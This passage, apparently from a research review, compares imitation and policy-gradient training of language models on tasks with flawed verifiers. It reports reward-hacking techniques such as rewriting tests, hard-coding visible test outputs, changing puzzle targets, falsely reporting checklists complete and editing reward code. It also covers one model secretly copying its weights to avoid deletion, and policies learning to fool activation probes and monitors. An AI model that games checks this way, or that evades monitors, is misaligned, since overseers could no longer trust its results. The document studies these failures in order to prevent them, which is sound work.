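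The length of training also matters, because a study that stops early may find imitation ahead when longer training could reverse the result. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations. By then its entropy, a measure of the variety in its responses, had dropped sharply. GRPO kept more variety and eventually overtook it. When they loosened the upper clipping limit for the Llama model, RAFT++ kept more variety and did better late in training. The grammar experiment showed the same early lead and later reversal.

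This loss of variety does the most harm when the starting model lacks the needed solutions. In the grammar task, the starting model almost never solved the hardest problems, so the policy had to assemble new shortcuts. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiments, expert iteration and PPO usually solved similar numbers of problems given 96 attempts at each. Training there mostly made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, which imitation can do well. Chaudhry's task fits this explanation less well, since the base model could solve 98% of a sample of test problems within 64 attempts. The small share of hard problems in the RFT training data may explain more of the gap there.

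Tuning can also decide a comparison. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method, while Chaudhry tuned only RFT. Havrilla and colleagues found that PPO was sensitive to its settings and collapsed after about a hundred updates without a sizeable KL penalty. Policy-gradient training can also have almost no effect when the training budget is small. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs. Sixty GRPO steps raised its score on difficult cases only from 0.309 to 0.325, while supervised training on correct answers raised it to 0.828. Xiong and colleagues had success with the same learning rate, but they used 1,024 prompts per iteration, whereas Sagtani and Garg used 16 per step.

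### True reward at equal proxy reward

A GRPO or imitation run that barely changes the model will also barely exploit the verifier. Chaudhry's single-round RFT hardly improved on the base model's 67.3%, and with a flawed verifier, such a run could look safe simply because it had learned little. The invented results below show how this can mislead.

| Model | Proxy reward: accepted responses | True reward: correct responses | Accepted errors |
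|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, end of training | 60% | 55% | 5% |
| GRPO, end of training | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 60% | 56% | 4% |

At the end of training, GRPO had four times as many accepted errors as RFT, but it had slightly fewer than RFT when their acceptance rates were equal. The extra errors came from further optimization, which also raised the true reward by 14 points.

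A fair test would compare true reward at equal proxy reward. Researchers would train the same starting model with each method, using the same prompts and the same flawed verifier, and save checkpoints throughout. They would then measure both rewards for every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts and plot true reward against proxy reward. If one method's curve lies below the other's at the same proxy reward, that method exploits the verifier more.

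If a pass-or-fail verifier accepts every correct response, precision is the true reward divided by the proxy reward. When two methods have equal proxy reward, the one with the higher true reward has a smaller share of errors among its accepted responses. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, researchers have to count the accepted errors separately, because those correct responses don't contribute to the proxy reward.

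A direct comparison must use the same sampling temperature for both methods. In Chaudhry's study, single-round RFT raised accuracy on sampled answers by 9 to 12 points but hardly changed it with greedy decoding. Two models that match at one temperature could therefore differ widely at another.

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO and concluded that KL divergence cannot replace proxy reward in this test. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an earlier comparison, in which human raters judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality at the same average proxy reward, although PPO had a higher KL divergence. However, best-of-n selected summaries without training on them, and the paper does not show the data.

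In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) also rejects ranking methods by their distance from the starting policy and advises against reporting only the difference between proxy and true reward. Adding 10 points to every proxy score would widen that difference without changing which responses score best, so studies should report both rewards.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) comes close to the required design. It uses the same degraded verifiers to rank a model's answers and to train a model with GRPO, then scores both with the true grader. For each use, it calculates how much of the attainable gain remains as the verifier gets worse. But ranking answers does not train the model to imitate them, and the paper does not compare the two methods at equal proxy reward. The training results also come from at most two runs per verifier.

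Even without matched checkpoints, a comparison is informative if one method has both higher proxy reward and fewer signs of exploitation. The grammar experiment favours GRPO in this way. The ReST translation experiment favours imitation, though the human translations in its training data may have kept the policy close to them. Neither study plots true reward against proxy reward for both methods.

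The outcome of a matched test may also depend on which accepted response is more common at the start. In the earlier example, with one correct response and one incorrect response that the verifier accepts, a plain policy gradient favours whichever is more common, while exact imitation preserves the odds between them. The table compares the two methods at a proxy reward of 90%, assuming that partly completed imitation also preserves the odds.

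| Starting policy | Correct under imitation | Correct under policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% correct, 5% accepted errors | 60% | 79% |
| 5% correct, 10% accepted errors | 30% | 11% |

The policy gradient does better in the first case and worse in the second, so a test with a single starting model could support either side. Researchers would need to vary how often the starting model uses the exploit.

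Direct comparisons should also match proxy reward separately on easy and hard problems. Two models could each have an average acceptance rate of 60%, one with 90% on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, the other with 70% and 50%. If accepted errors are concentrated on hard problems, the second model could have a higher overall error share even if both were equally reliable on problems of the same difficulty.

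## Experiments in which cheating passes the tests

In the grammar experiment, the accepted errors were careless steps that happened to pass. A model that writes code can also defeat the check, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Most experiments on this kind of cheating use either imitation or a policy gradient, but one study used both, one after the other.

### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

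*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number game Countdown into a coding task. The model has to reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with basic arithmetic, using each exactly once. For example, it can reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 by calculating 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

The puzzle comes as two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test. The model returns edited versions of both files, and the verifier runs the returned test on the returned answer. The model can pass without solving the puzzle by rewriting the test so that it accepts anything or by changing the target to a number it has already reached. A separate program computes the true reward by checking the answer against the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues used this reward for measurement but not in the main training runs.

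They first had a teacher model, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, write about 16,000 solutions, and kept the 15,599 that passed the flawed test. About 190 of these (1.2%) cheated. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct answer, so the accepted errors again came from problems that were hard for the model. The filtered data still had a precision of almost 99%, far higher than the unit tests achieved in the earlier experiments.

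Khalifa and colleagues tested eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained them directly with GRPO on the flawed test, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then had those six models imitate the filtered solutions before GRPO. All six began GRPO with cheating rates near zero, but their results then differed.

| Model | Cheating after imitation and GRPO |
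|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | over 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | below 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | below 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | near zero |

The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is for greedy decoding. With random sampling at temperature 1, it cheated on 85% of puzzles.

After a single round of imitation, cheating was about as rare as it was in the data, as the theory of exact imitation predicts. But that round also taught some models a way to cheat that GRPO could amplify. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-7B after the imitation stage would have seen almost no cheating and might have concluded that the filter was good enough.

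This result differs from the simple softmax model of a policy gradient, in which the more common accepted response becomes even more common relative to the rarer one. The difference probably arises because the same cheat works on every puzzle, while each puzzle needs its own correct answer. Reinforcing the cheat on one puzzle makes it more likely on all the others. Cheating is also the only response that passes when the model cannot solve a puzzle. If the model cheats 1.2% of the time, about 9% of groups of eight responses will contain at least one cheat, or roughly three groups in a batch of 32 puzzles. When a cheat is the only success in its group, GRPO gives it a very large weight.

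GRPO can also amplify an error that is already common. In the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, it raised the error share from 56.2% to 97.8%, while the share of all responses that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Distillation and self-training

Countdown-Code used training data from a stronger teacher, so it tested distillation rather than rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a model's own samples. The difference matters for the safety argument because a teacher can supply tricks that the student would never have found on its own.

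The six resistant models evidently cheated too rarely for GRPO to reinforce the behavior, so one round of RFT on their own samples would probably have included few cheats or none. The two susceptible models must have cheated at least occasionally for GRPO to reinforce cheating, and those samples would also have passed the flawed test and entered an RFT data set. Khalifa and colleagues did not try self-training, so their result is a warning about weakly filtered data in general but only indirect evidence about RFT.

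The demonstrations may also have determined how the models cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated after imitation and GRPO, it rewrote the test more than 99.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from GRPO alone, always changed the target instead. In the puzzle above, it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and replaced the target of 57 with 175. But the two models differ in size as well as training, so imitation may not explain the difference.

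Not all tasks produce a resistant majority. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming-contest problems, without an imitation stage. The model could not see the tests, which had three known loopholes. One let a program pass by returning a special object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The model's pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A model can therefore start cheating through policy-gradient training alone, as well as by imitating cheats.

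### Varying the share of cheating examples

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples directly. They built imitation sets of 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating solutions. They trained three 3-billion-parameter models on each set, then trained them further with GRPO.

| Model | Cheating after GRPO, 5% set | Cheating after GRPO, 10% and 20% sets |
|---|---|---|
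| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45–52% |

The sharp rise in cheating came latest with the 5% set in all three models. The share affected only how quickly cheating spread in Llama, but it also affected the final level of cheating in the two Qwen models.

The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time after training on the 5% set, which contained 100 cheating solutions, but less than 20% of the time after training on the original data, which contained about 190. The original set was almost eight times as large, so models trained on it also saw many more honest solutions.

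Honest examples may even have made one model cheat less. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles after GRPO alone, but on only 19% when it imitated the 5% set before GRPO. Learning to solve more puzzles honestly may have left it with less to gain from cheating. The experiment with 2,000 examples had no version without cheating, so it can't confirm this explanation.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which small Qwen3 models could exploit loopholes in programming problems. They measured the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. When other conditions also differed, some models that cheated more often before training took longer to reach that point than models that had cheated less.

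Cheating also got worse when training moved from easy problems to hard ones, and it spread sooner when more responses were drawn per problem. A better ordering of the same problems let Deng and colleagues train for nearly twice as long before cheating took over. Timing also varied between runs with identical settings. When they used the median of five such runs to predict the median of five others, the error averaged 24%. The Countdown-Code result therefore supports only the claim that a higher share of cheating examples brings more or earlier cheating when the model and the training recipe stay the same.

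### Removing the cheating examples first

In another run, Khalifa and colleagues deleted every cheating solution from the imitation data, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and then ran GRPO with the same flawed test. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other condition they tried.

This run also shows that the model could learn to solve about 78% of the puzzles, so at most about 22% were beyond its reach. Yet after imitating the uncleaned data, it cheated on 96%. GRPO had therefore taught it to cheat on about three quarters of all the puzzles even though it could have learned to solve them.

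The model used in the cleaned run also did not cheat when trained with GRPO alone. Cleaning might not have been enough for Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which found ways to cheat without any demonstrations. Cleaning also required a perfect check of correctness, which developers rarely have, and in other experiments even accurate filters failed to prevent cheating.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to suppress cheating during GRPO, after training the model to imitate the uncleaned data. Prompts that prohibited editing the test reduced cheating but also made the model worse at solving puzzles honestly, and with the strictest wording it stopped solving them altogether. Reducing the reward for cheating by a quarter, a half or three quarters worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. This penalty did not require an independent check of the arithmetic, because any successful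 cheat has to alter the test or the puzzle, so it can be detected by comparing the files.

### Expert iteration on exploitable tasks

Two studies from 2024 tested whether expert iteration can itself teach a model to exploit a grader. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions with flawed rewards. For example, some rewards favoured answers that agreed with a user's opinion or mistaken belief, and others favoured the answer for which a grader had promised the most points. The model reasoned in a scratchpad that the grader did not read.

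Each round sampled five responses to each of 400 prompts and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. After 15 rounds, the model exploited the reward 2.6 times as often on four kinds of task it had not trained on. The increase varied by task.

- In code selection, the model chose between a sound program and one that merely listed the expected test results. One of the tests was wrong, so only the second program passed them all. Exploitation rose by 19 percentage points.
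- In the email task, the model acted as an assistant that decided which messages its user should read, and it earned the reward by hiding a complaint about its own conduct. Exploitation rose by 1 point.

According to another language model's review of sampled scratchpads, after training the model also reasoned more often about how its answer would be graded. This habit could help a model exploit tasks that otherwise have little in common, which may explain why the exploitation spread to other tasks.

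These training tasks favoured exploitation much more than ordinary ones do, because only exploitative responses earned full reward. On most real tasks, correct responses can pass too. Under these conditions, best-of-5 selection quickly makes exploitation more common. If a model exploits the reward 5% of the time and each round of training reproduces the selected responses exactly, the rate rises to 23% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after three. The experiment shows that expert iteration can teach exploitation and that this behaviour can carry over to other tasks. It does not show whether a rare exploit would spread when most accepted responses are honest.

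A smaller experiment in the same study used a single round. Nishimura-Gasparian sampled GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to opinion questions, kept those that agreed with the user, and fine-tuned the model on 500 of them. On all the other tasks except code selection and the email task, the fine-tuned model earned more of the flawed reward than either the original model or one trained on 500 unfiltered answers. One round of training on its own samples was enough to make the model more exploitative on related tasks, though every example in this data set was an exploit.

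### Sampling with and without reflection

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found that the way a developer draws samples can change how far gaming spreads. They trained GPT-4o-mini on a sequence of tasks, adapted from Denison and colleagues (2024), in which the model can earn a high reward only by misbehaving.

1. Agree with a user's philosophical views.
2. Overrate a user's bad poetry.
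3. Falsely report that a checklist is complete, when a note on the list warns that the user will check.
4. Do the same without the note.
5. Edit the code that calculates the model's own reward. This task served only as a test, never for training.

For each of the first four tasks, the researchers sampled responses from the latest model, kept those with a high enough reward, and fine-tuned the model on them. If fewer than ten responses qualified on a task, they stopped the run.

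The experiment compared two ways of drawing samples, with the same limit on how much text the model could write. In the standard method, the model had one attempt at each prompt. In the alternative, it had up to five attempts in one conversation, and after each failure it saw the reward and was asked to reflect on how to do better. The training data then included only the successful attempt. The table gives the number of training examples in each of three runs.

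| Training task | Single attempts | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with views | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Overrating poetry | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Checklist with warning | too few, too few, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Checklist without warning | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

With single attempts, two of the three runs stopped at the third task, and the model did not edit its reward code in any run. With reflection, two runs finished, and in both the final model occasionally edited its reward code during testing, even though the tests allowed only one attempt and no reflection.

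Selection can reinforce only the cheating that gets sampled, but reflection can make cheating more likely to be sampled. Before training, GPT-4o-mini never gamed either checklist task in 10,240 single attempts, so a filter would have had no gamed outputs to keep. With reflection, it gamed the checklist task that had no warning in about 2% of conversations. The risk therefore depends on the probability of cheating under the actual sampling procedure, which can be much higher than under the policy alone. STaR's rationalization step, which samples solutions with the answer in view, has a similar effect.

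In one run, ordinary expert iteration also led the model to game a task that the original model had never gamed. After training on the first two tasks, the model produced 19 examples of gaming on the third, and after training on those, it produced 342 on the fourth. Each step made the next kind of gaming common enough to select.

However, the evidence that reflection makes gaming spread further is weak. Each kind of run was repeated only three times, some fine-tuning sets had only 10 or 12 examples, and one of the reflection runs stopped early. Neither this study nor the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo trained a model with a policy gradient for comparison.

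### How far learned exploitation spreads

Exploits learned during policy-gradient training can also carry over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave their Countdown-Code models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset benchmarks. The models could see up to three of each problem's tests. The researchers then used a language model to look for cheating in the solutions that passed these visible tests.

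| Model | HumanEval, before GRPO | HumanEval, after GRPO | LeetCodeDataset, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after imitation) | 17% | 10% |

On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to rewrite the test, but on HumanEval the models instead hard-coded the expected outputs of the visible tests into their solutions. One problem was to write a function that squares or cubes certain numbers in a list, depending on their positions, and then adds up the whole list. One model wrote a program that returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for 1, 4, 9, as the tests required, and 0 for everything else.

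In Qwen3-8B, cheating spread mostly during GRPO, since the rate was still 3% after imitation. As Khalifa and colleagues increased the penalty for cheating on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. The models trained with different penalties had imitated the same data, so rewarding cheats during GRPO probably accounts for much of the rise in cheating.

Imitation can also spread exploitation widely if the data contain enough of it. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes 1,073 conversations written by GPT-4o in which an assistant games a stated measure on a harmless task, such as writing a poem. Models fine-tuned on these conversations later gave some harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and in one case a model tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying its weights. The contrast with Qwen3-8B may therefore reflect the share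 of exploitative examples more than the training method, since that share was 100% in this data set and about 1% in the other.

Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop cheating from spreading. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning cheated on 49.8% of coding tasks under its training system prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. Khalifa and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the model is told during training that it may exploit the loophole, and the instruction is later removed. Their models cheated on nearly every puzzle with the instruction and on almost none without it. But in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the same technique suppressed cheating only partly and inconsistently.

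Evidence from widely used models is broader but harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the average exploitation rate in seven of eight test environments. Developers rarely publish their training tasks, so the increase could have occurred because training rewarded exploits or because it had other effects, such as making models examine more closely how a task works.

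### Near misses for a direct comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared expert iteration with a policy gradient on the same model in an environment where it could cheat the tests. Countdown-Code used imitation and GRPO in sequence rather than comparing them. Chaudhry compared expert iteration with a policy gradient on the same prompts, but used an exact verifier that the model could not exploit.

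EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports experiments with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than EleutherAI expected. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended cheating to new problems much more readily than Qwen3 models did. Because this comparison is between model families, it does not establish how repeated imitation of a model's own accepted samples would compare with a policy gradient.

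A direct comparison of imitation with policy gradient could also depend on which policy-gradient method is used. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an exploitable reward to train models that handle images and text, with GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and RLOO. With a 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO led to far less exploitation than the other two, but the ranking changed with model size. Imitation might therefore lead to less exploitation of a verifier than RLOO but more than GRPO.

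Countdown-Code would suit the missing experiment because its true reward is exact and takes little compute. Researchers could start from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had imitated the uncleaned data and continue with either GRPO or expert iteration on the same puzzles. Suppose this model solves 80% of the puzzles on half of its attempts, never solves the rest, and cheats on 1.2% of attempts at every puzzle. With enough samples, exact imitation of the accepted responses would raise cheating to 100% on the unsolvable puzzles but only to about 2% on the others. The overall rate would be about 22%, and further rounds would not change it. If expert iteration instead approached the 96% seen under GRPO, the extra cheating would have to come from the model generalizing the trick from puzzles it could not solve to puzzles it could.

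## Experiments in which every cheating sample is removed

When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the cheating solutions from their Countdown-Code data, the model they trained did not start cheating during GRPO. But a model can also learn to cheat from training data that contains no cheating answers, so a better filter is not always enough.

### Honest answers to a prompt that encourages cheating

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems adapted from Nishimura-Gasparian's. Each prompt included a few test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but one test listed 20 as the correct output for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails this test, so a program can pass it only by special-casing, which means recognizing the input and returning the wrong answer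 listed in the test.

The experiment had three steps.

1. Sample ten answers to each problem under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or go unrewarded. GPT-4o-mini cheated 28% of the time under this prompt.
2. Discard every cheating answer and keep one honest answer per problem. A language model judged the answers and the researchers checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples.
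3. Fine-tune the model on these examples with the system prompt removed.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. As a control, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on honest answers with the system prompt kept in, and cheating fell. They also repeated both versions of the fine-tuning using only cheating answers.

| Training answers | System prompt kept | System prompt removed |
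|---|---|---|
| All honest | cheating fell | cheating rose |
| All cheating | slightly more cheating than with honest answers and no prompt | most cheating |

Training on honest answers with the prompt removed thus produced nearly as much cheating as training on cheating answers with the prompt kept. This comparison makes the effect of the honest answers look larger than it is, because a model that sees the prompt during training can learn to cheat only when told to. When the prompt was removed in both cases, training on cheating answers still led to more cheating than training on honest ones.

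The researchers then fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

### Imitating the reasoning along with the answer

Each training example contains some reasoning $z$ followed by a program $y$. With $x$ as the prompt without the encouragement to cheat, the supervised loss on one example splits into two parts:

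$$-\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Reducing the first part teaches the model to reason under a neutral prompt as it did when encouraged to cheat, and reducing the second teaches it to write an honest program after such reasoning. The filter checked only the program, so suspicious reasoning could enter the data just as useless steps in accepted solutions do, which the model then learns to imitate.

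Much of the reasoning concerned the tests. A language model classified 50% of the honest examples as mentioning a test case, 32% as stating an intention to pass the tests, and 20% as calling a test wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the reasoning included a remark that the test was wrong and a discussion of adding a condition to satisfy it, but the final program was correct. Most examples were less suspicious than this one. The researchers drew ten at random and considered seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

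An invented example shows how training on honest answers could increase cheating. Suppose a model cheats half the time when its reasoning focuses on passing the tests and 2% of the time otherwise. Under a neutral prompt, 10% of its responses contain such reasoning, so it cheats 6.8% of the time. Under the encouraging prompt, 60% contain it, so the model cheats 30.8% of the time. Discarding the cheating responses removes half of those that focus on the tests, but the other half still make up 43% of what remains.

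If training passes on this habit of reasoning without changing how often each kind of reasoning leads to cheating, the results resemble the experiment.

| Model and training | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt removed, model rarely dwells on tests | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Prompt kept | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Prompt removed, model already dwells on tests 60% of the time | 30.8% | 22.8% |

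The last row would explain why GPT-4.1 improved on data that made GPT-4o worse. If the model imitated whole responses exactly, cheating would fall to zero in every row, because no training example ends in a cheat. For cheating to rise in the first row, the model only has to learn the reasoning more thoroughly than the honest answers that follow it. Cheating in that row would stay level if dwelling on the tests led to cheating about 13% of the time instead of 50%. One reader of the post suggested that training might not lower the rate that far. A model may already have firm tendencies about its final answers, so 146 honest ones add little, while the unusual reasoning is newer to it.

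The experiment can't confirm that the reasoning caused the rise. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that don't seem to express it, may also have contributed. This generally requires the two models to share a base model, so the rise in GPT-4o suggests that subliminal learning isn't the whole explanation. It may still have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest. Fine-tuning on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with readers that this would be valuable, but reported no result.

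Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning resembles the control, since it samples and trains with the same prompt. But changing the prompt between sampling and training is not unusual. STaR's rationalization step deletes its hint before training, and the reflection experiment of McKee-Reid and colleagues left the failed attempts out of the training data. Azarbal and colleagues think their prompt change is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Their result is better read as a warning about any procedure that trains a model on responses without the full context that produced them.

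### Which problems survive the filter

Removing cheating samples also shifts the training data toward problems on which the model rarely cheats. If the model cheats on one problem 90% of the time and on another 10% of the time, and both are sampled equally often, the filter keeps on average nine times as many samples from the second problem as from the first.

One reader argued that this could explain the part of the effect that carried over to other models. On a problem that offers little opportunity to cheat, a response that talks about cheating and then doesn't cheat may be the most cheating-minded response the model gives. If most of the data comes from such problems, imitating these responses could push the model towards cheating even though each answer is honest. The reader proposed drawing several answers to each problem, dropping from the training and test sets any problem on which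 the model almost always cheats, and training on exactly one honest answer to each of the rest. He gave an 80% chance that this would at least halve the effect in other models.

Azarbal and colleagues replied that their data already came from a similar procedure, in which they drew ten answers per problem and randomly picked an honest one if there were any. With ten draws, a problem on which the model cheats 90% of the time has a 65% chance of staying in the data, and one on which it cheats half the time almost always stays. The effect in other models therefore appeared even with most of the proposed correction already in place. It might have been larger without the ten draws, but they didn't report that comparison, and some of the problems on which the model cheats most often may still have dropped out.

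The reader also proposed removing responses that state an intention to pass the tests. Azarbal expected that selecting answers whose reasoning did not mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The post and its discussion give no results for either filter.

Filtering makes training differ from testing even when the set of problems is perfectly balanced. The problems come from the same source, but the model trains only on honest responses and has to produce its own responses at test time. One participant in the discussion pointed this out after another remarked that similar earlier experiments had all involved a shift between training and testing.

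### Could mislabelled cheats explain the result?

Another reader suggested that the judge had missed some cheating answers. Azarbal and colleagues replied that with only 146 examples, they could read many by hand. They also looked more closely at reasoning that contained words such as "test" or "incorrect". They found two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed, and they removed these before training. They published the data and the judge's code.

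They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasons and then picks either a sound program or a special-cased one. The choice itself shows whether the model cheated, so no judge is needed.

The control also trained on filtered answers, yet its cheating fell, which is another reason to doubt that missed cheats caused the rise. This doesn't completely rule them out, because a leftover cheat might do less harm when the prompt that asked for it is still there. But two or three missed cheats would have been about 2% of the data, close to the share in the original Countdown-Code set, and fine-tuning on that set left cheating near zero until GRPO began.

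The small data set casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. Fine-tuning on 146 short examples can change a model's behavior without teaching it much about when that behavior is appropriate, and a longer run on a larger set of honest answers might eventually suppress cheating. The experiment also covered only one kind of coding task and its multiple-choice variant. It shows that training only on clean answers does not always prevent cheating, but gives little indication of how often a real training set would cause the problem.

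### Screening and penalties in reinforcement learning

Filtering can also happen during policy-gradient training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt names the function that will test the answer, and a loophole lets the model replace that function with its own. In an earlier set of runs in this environment, the untrained model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of responses. After training without countermeasures, it cheated on 79% of test problems. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

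A monitor, a second checker that looks for cheating, can be used in two ways. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged response, so GRPO can make the response less likely. Screening drops the response from the update, so it has zero weight, like a rejected response in RFT.

With a perfect monitor, the earlier runs ended with about 0% cheating under penalties and 0.9% under screening. The 0.9% is surprising because no cheating response had contributed to any update. Correct solutions that also replaced the test function had passed the monitor and became more common during training.

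An invented example suggests why. In it, 100 of 1,000 responses replace the test function, and the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the function.

| | Replaces the function | Leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 20 | 180 |
| Does not solve it | 80 (cheating) | 720 |

Screening removes the 80 cheating responses. All the remaining responses that replace the function succeed, compared with only 20% of the others, so GRPO reinforces replacing the function. If a penalty instead cancels the reward for passing, the 80 cheating responses stay in the update as failures. The success rate is then 20% whether or not a response replaces the function, so GRPO favours neither approach.

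RFT avoids this distortion because it also discards the 720 honest failures. Of the 200 responses left, 20 replace the function, the same 10% as before. In this example, a perfect filter is therefore safer with RFT than with GRPO. Researchers have not tested this, and a model that keeps replacing the function could still cheat when it fails to solve a problem.

Penalties also have an advantage when the monitor is imperfect. In this environment, a passing response earns 3.5, a failing one earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average once the model solves 35% of problems. At the 20% it solved before training, the same calculation gives 0.8, no better than cheating. Screening leaves missed cheats with the full 3.5 and doesn't penalize the ones it catches, so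 it can slow the growth of cheating but doesn't directly discourage it.

This agrees with the earlier runs, in which cheating rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with penalties. In one screening run, the monitor eventually discarded more than half of each batch, and the cheats it missed made up most of what was left. However, at the same monitor strength, models trained with screening scored 2.3 points higher on honest coding than those trained with penalties, probably because penalizing an innocent response also discourages whatever was good about it.

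The earlier experiments used only three runs per setting. Wong and colleagues used ten and found that the choice between screening and penalties depends on the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, penalties taught the policy to change its activations so that the probe no longer detected cheating. Screening prevented this, although the policy could still learn kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a language model reading the responses, screening had no advantage over penalties. Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, but they found that no intervention stopped cheating completely without some loss of performance.

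The type of error a monitor made mattered more than its overall accuracy. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made random mistakes matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate, again because random mistakes gave the policy nothing to exploit.

### Cheating that the monitor does not recognize

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied monitors that reliably detect some kinds of cheating and never detect others. In their small test environments, both filtering and penalties nearly eliminated the detected kinds, but the models then cheated in ways the monitors missed. A developer who used the same monitor to evaluate such a model could conclude that it was honest.

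Their alternative, gradient routing, keeps the flagged responses but limits which weights they update. They add two sets of new weights to the model. Unflagged responses update both sets, while flagged responses update only one, called the forget adapter. After training, they delete the forget adapter and use the model with the other set. The monitor doesn't change the reward, so training doesn't reward the policy for evading it.

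Routing reduced both detected and undetected cheating. During reinforcement learning, a policy that can already earn full reward by cheating in detected ways gains less from finding others. The forget adapter may also learn something common to all cheating, so that deleting the adapter removes undetected kinds too. Ward and colleagues say they have limited evidence on how this works. Routing can fail if the two kinds of cheating have too little in common, and it sometimes reduced performance on the intended task. The researchers also chose environments in which they knew penalties would fail.

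Ward and colleagues also tested imitation by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recordings of stronger models doing multi-step programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating. To simulate an imperfect monitor, they labelled a random fifth of the cheating recordings. Removing those would cut the data by 10% and leave a set that was still 44% cheating. For comparison, they removed every cheating recording, as a perfect filter would. They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that told them to cheat.

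| Training | Cheating when told to cheat | Cheating otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 30% | below about 5% |
| Perfect filter | about 30% | below about 5% |
| Gradient routing, a fifth of cheats labelled | 0% | below about 5% |

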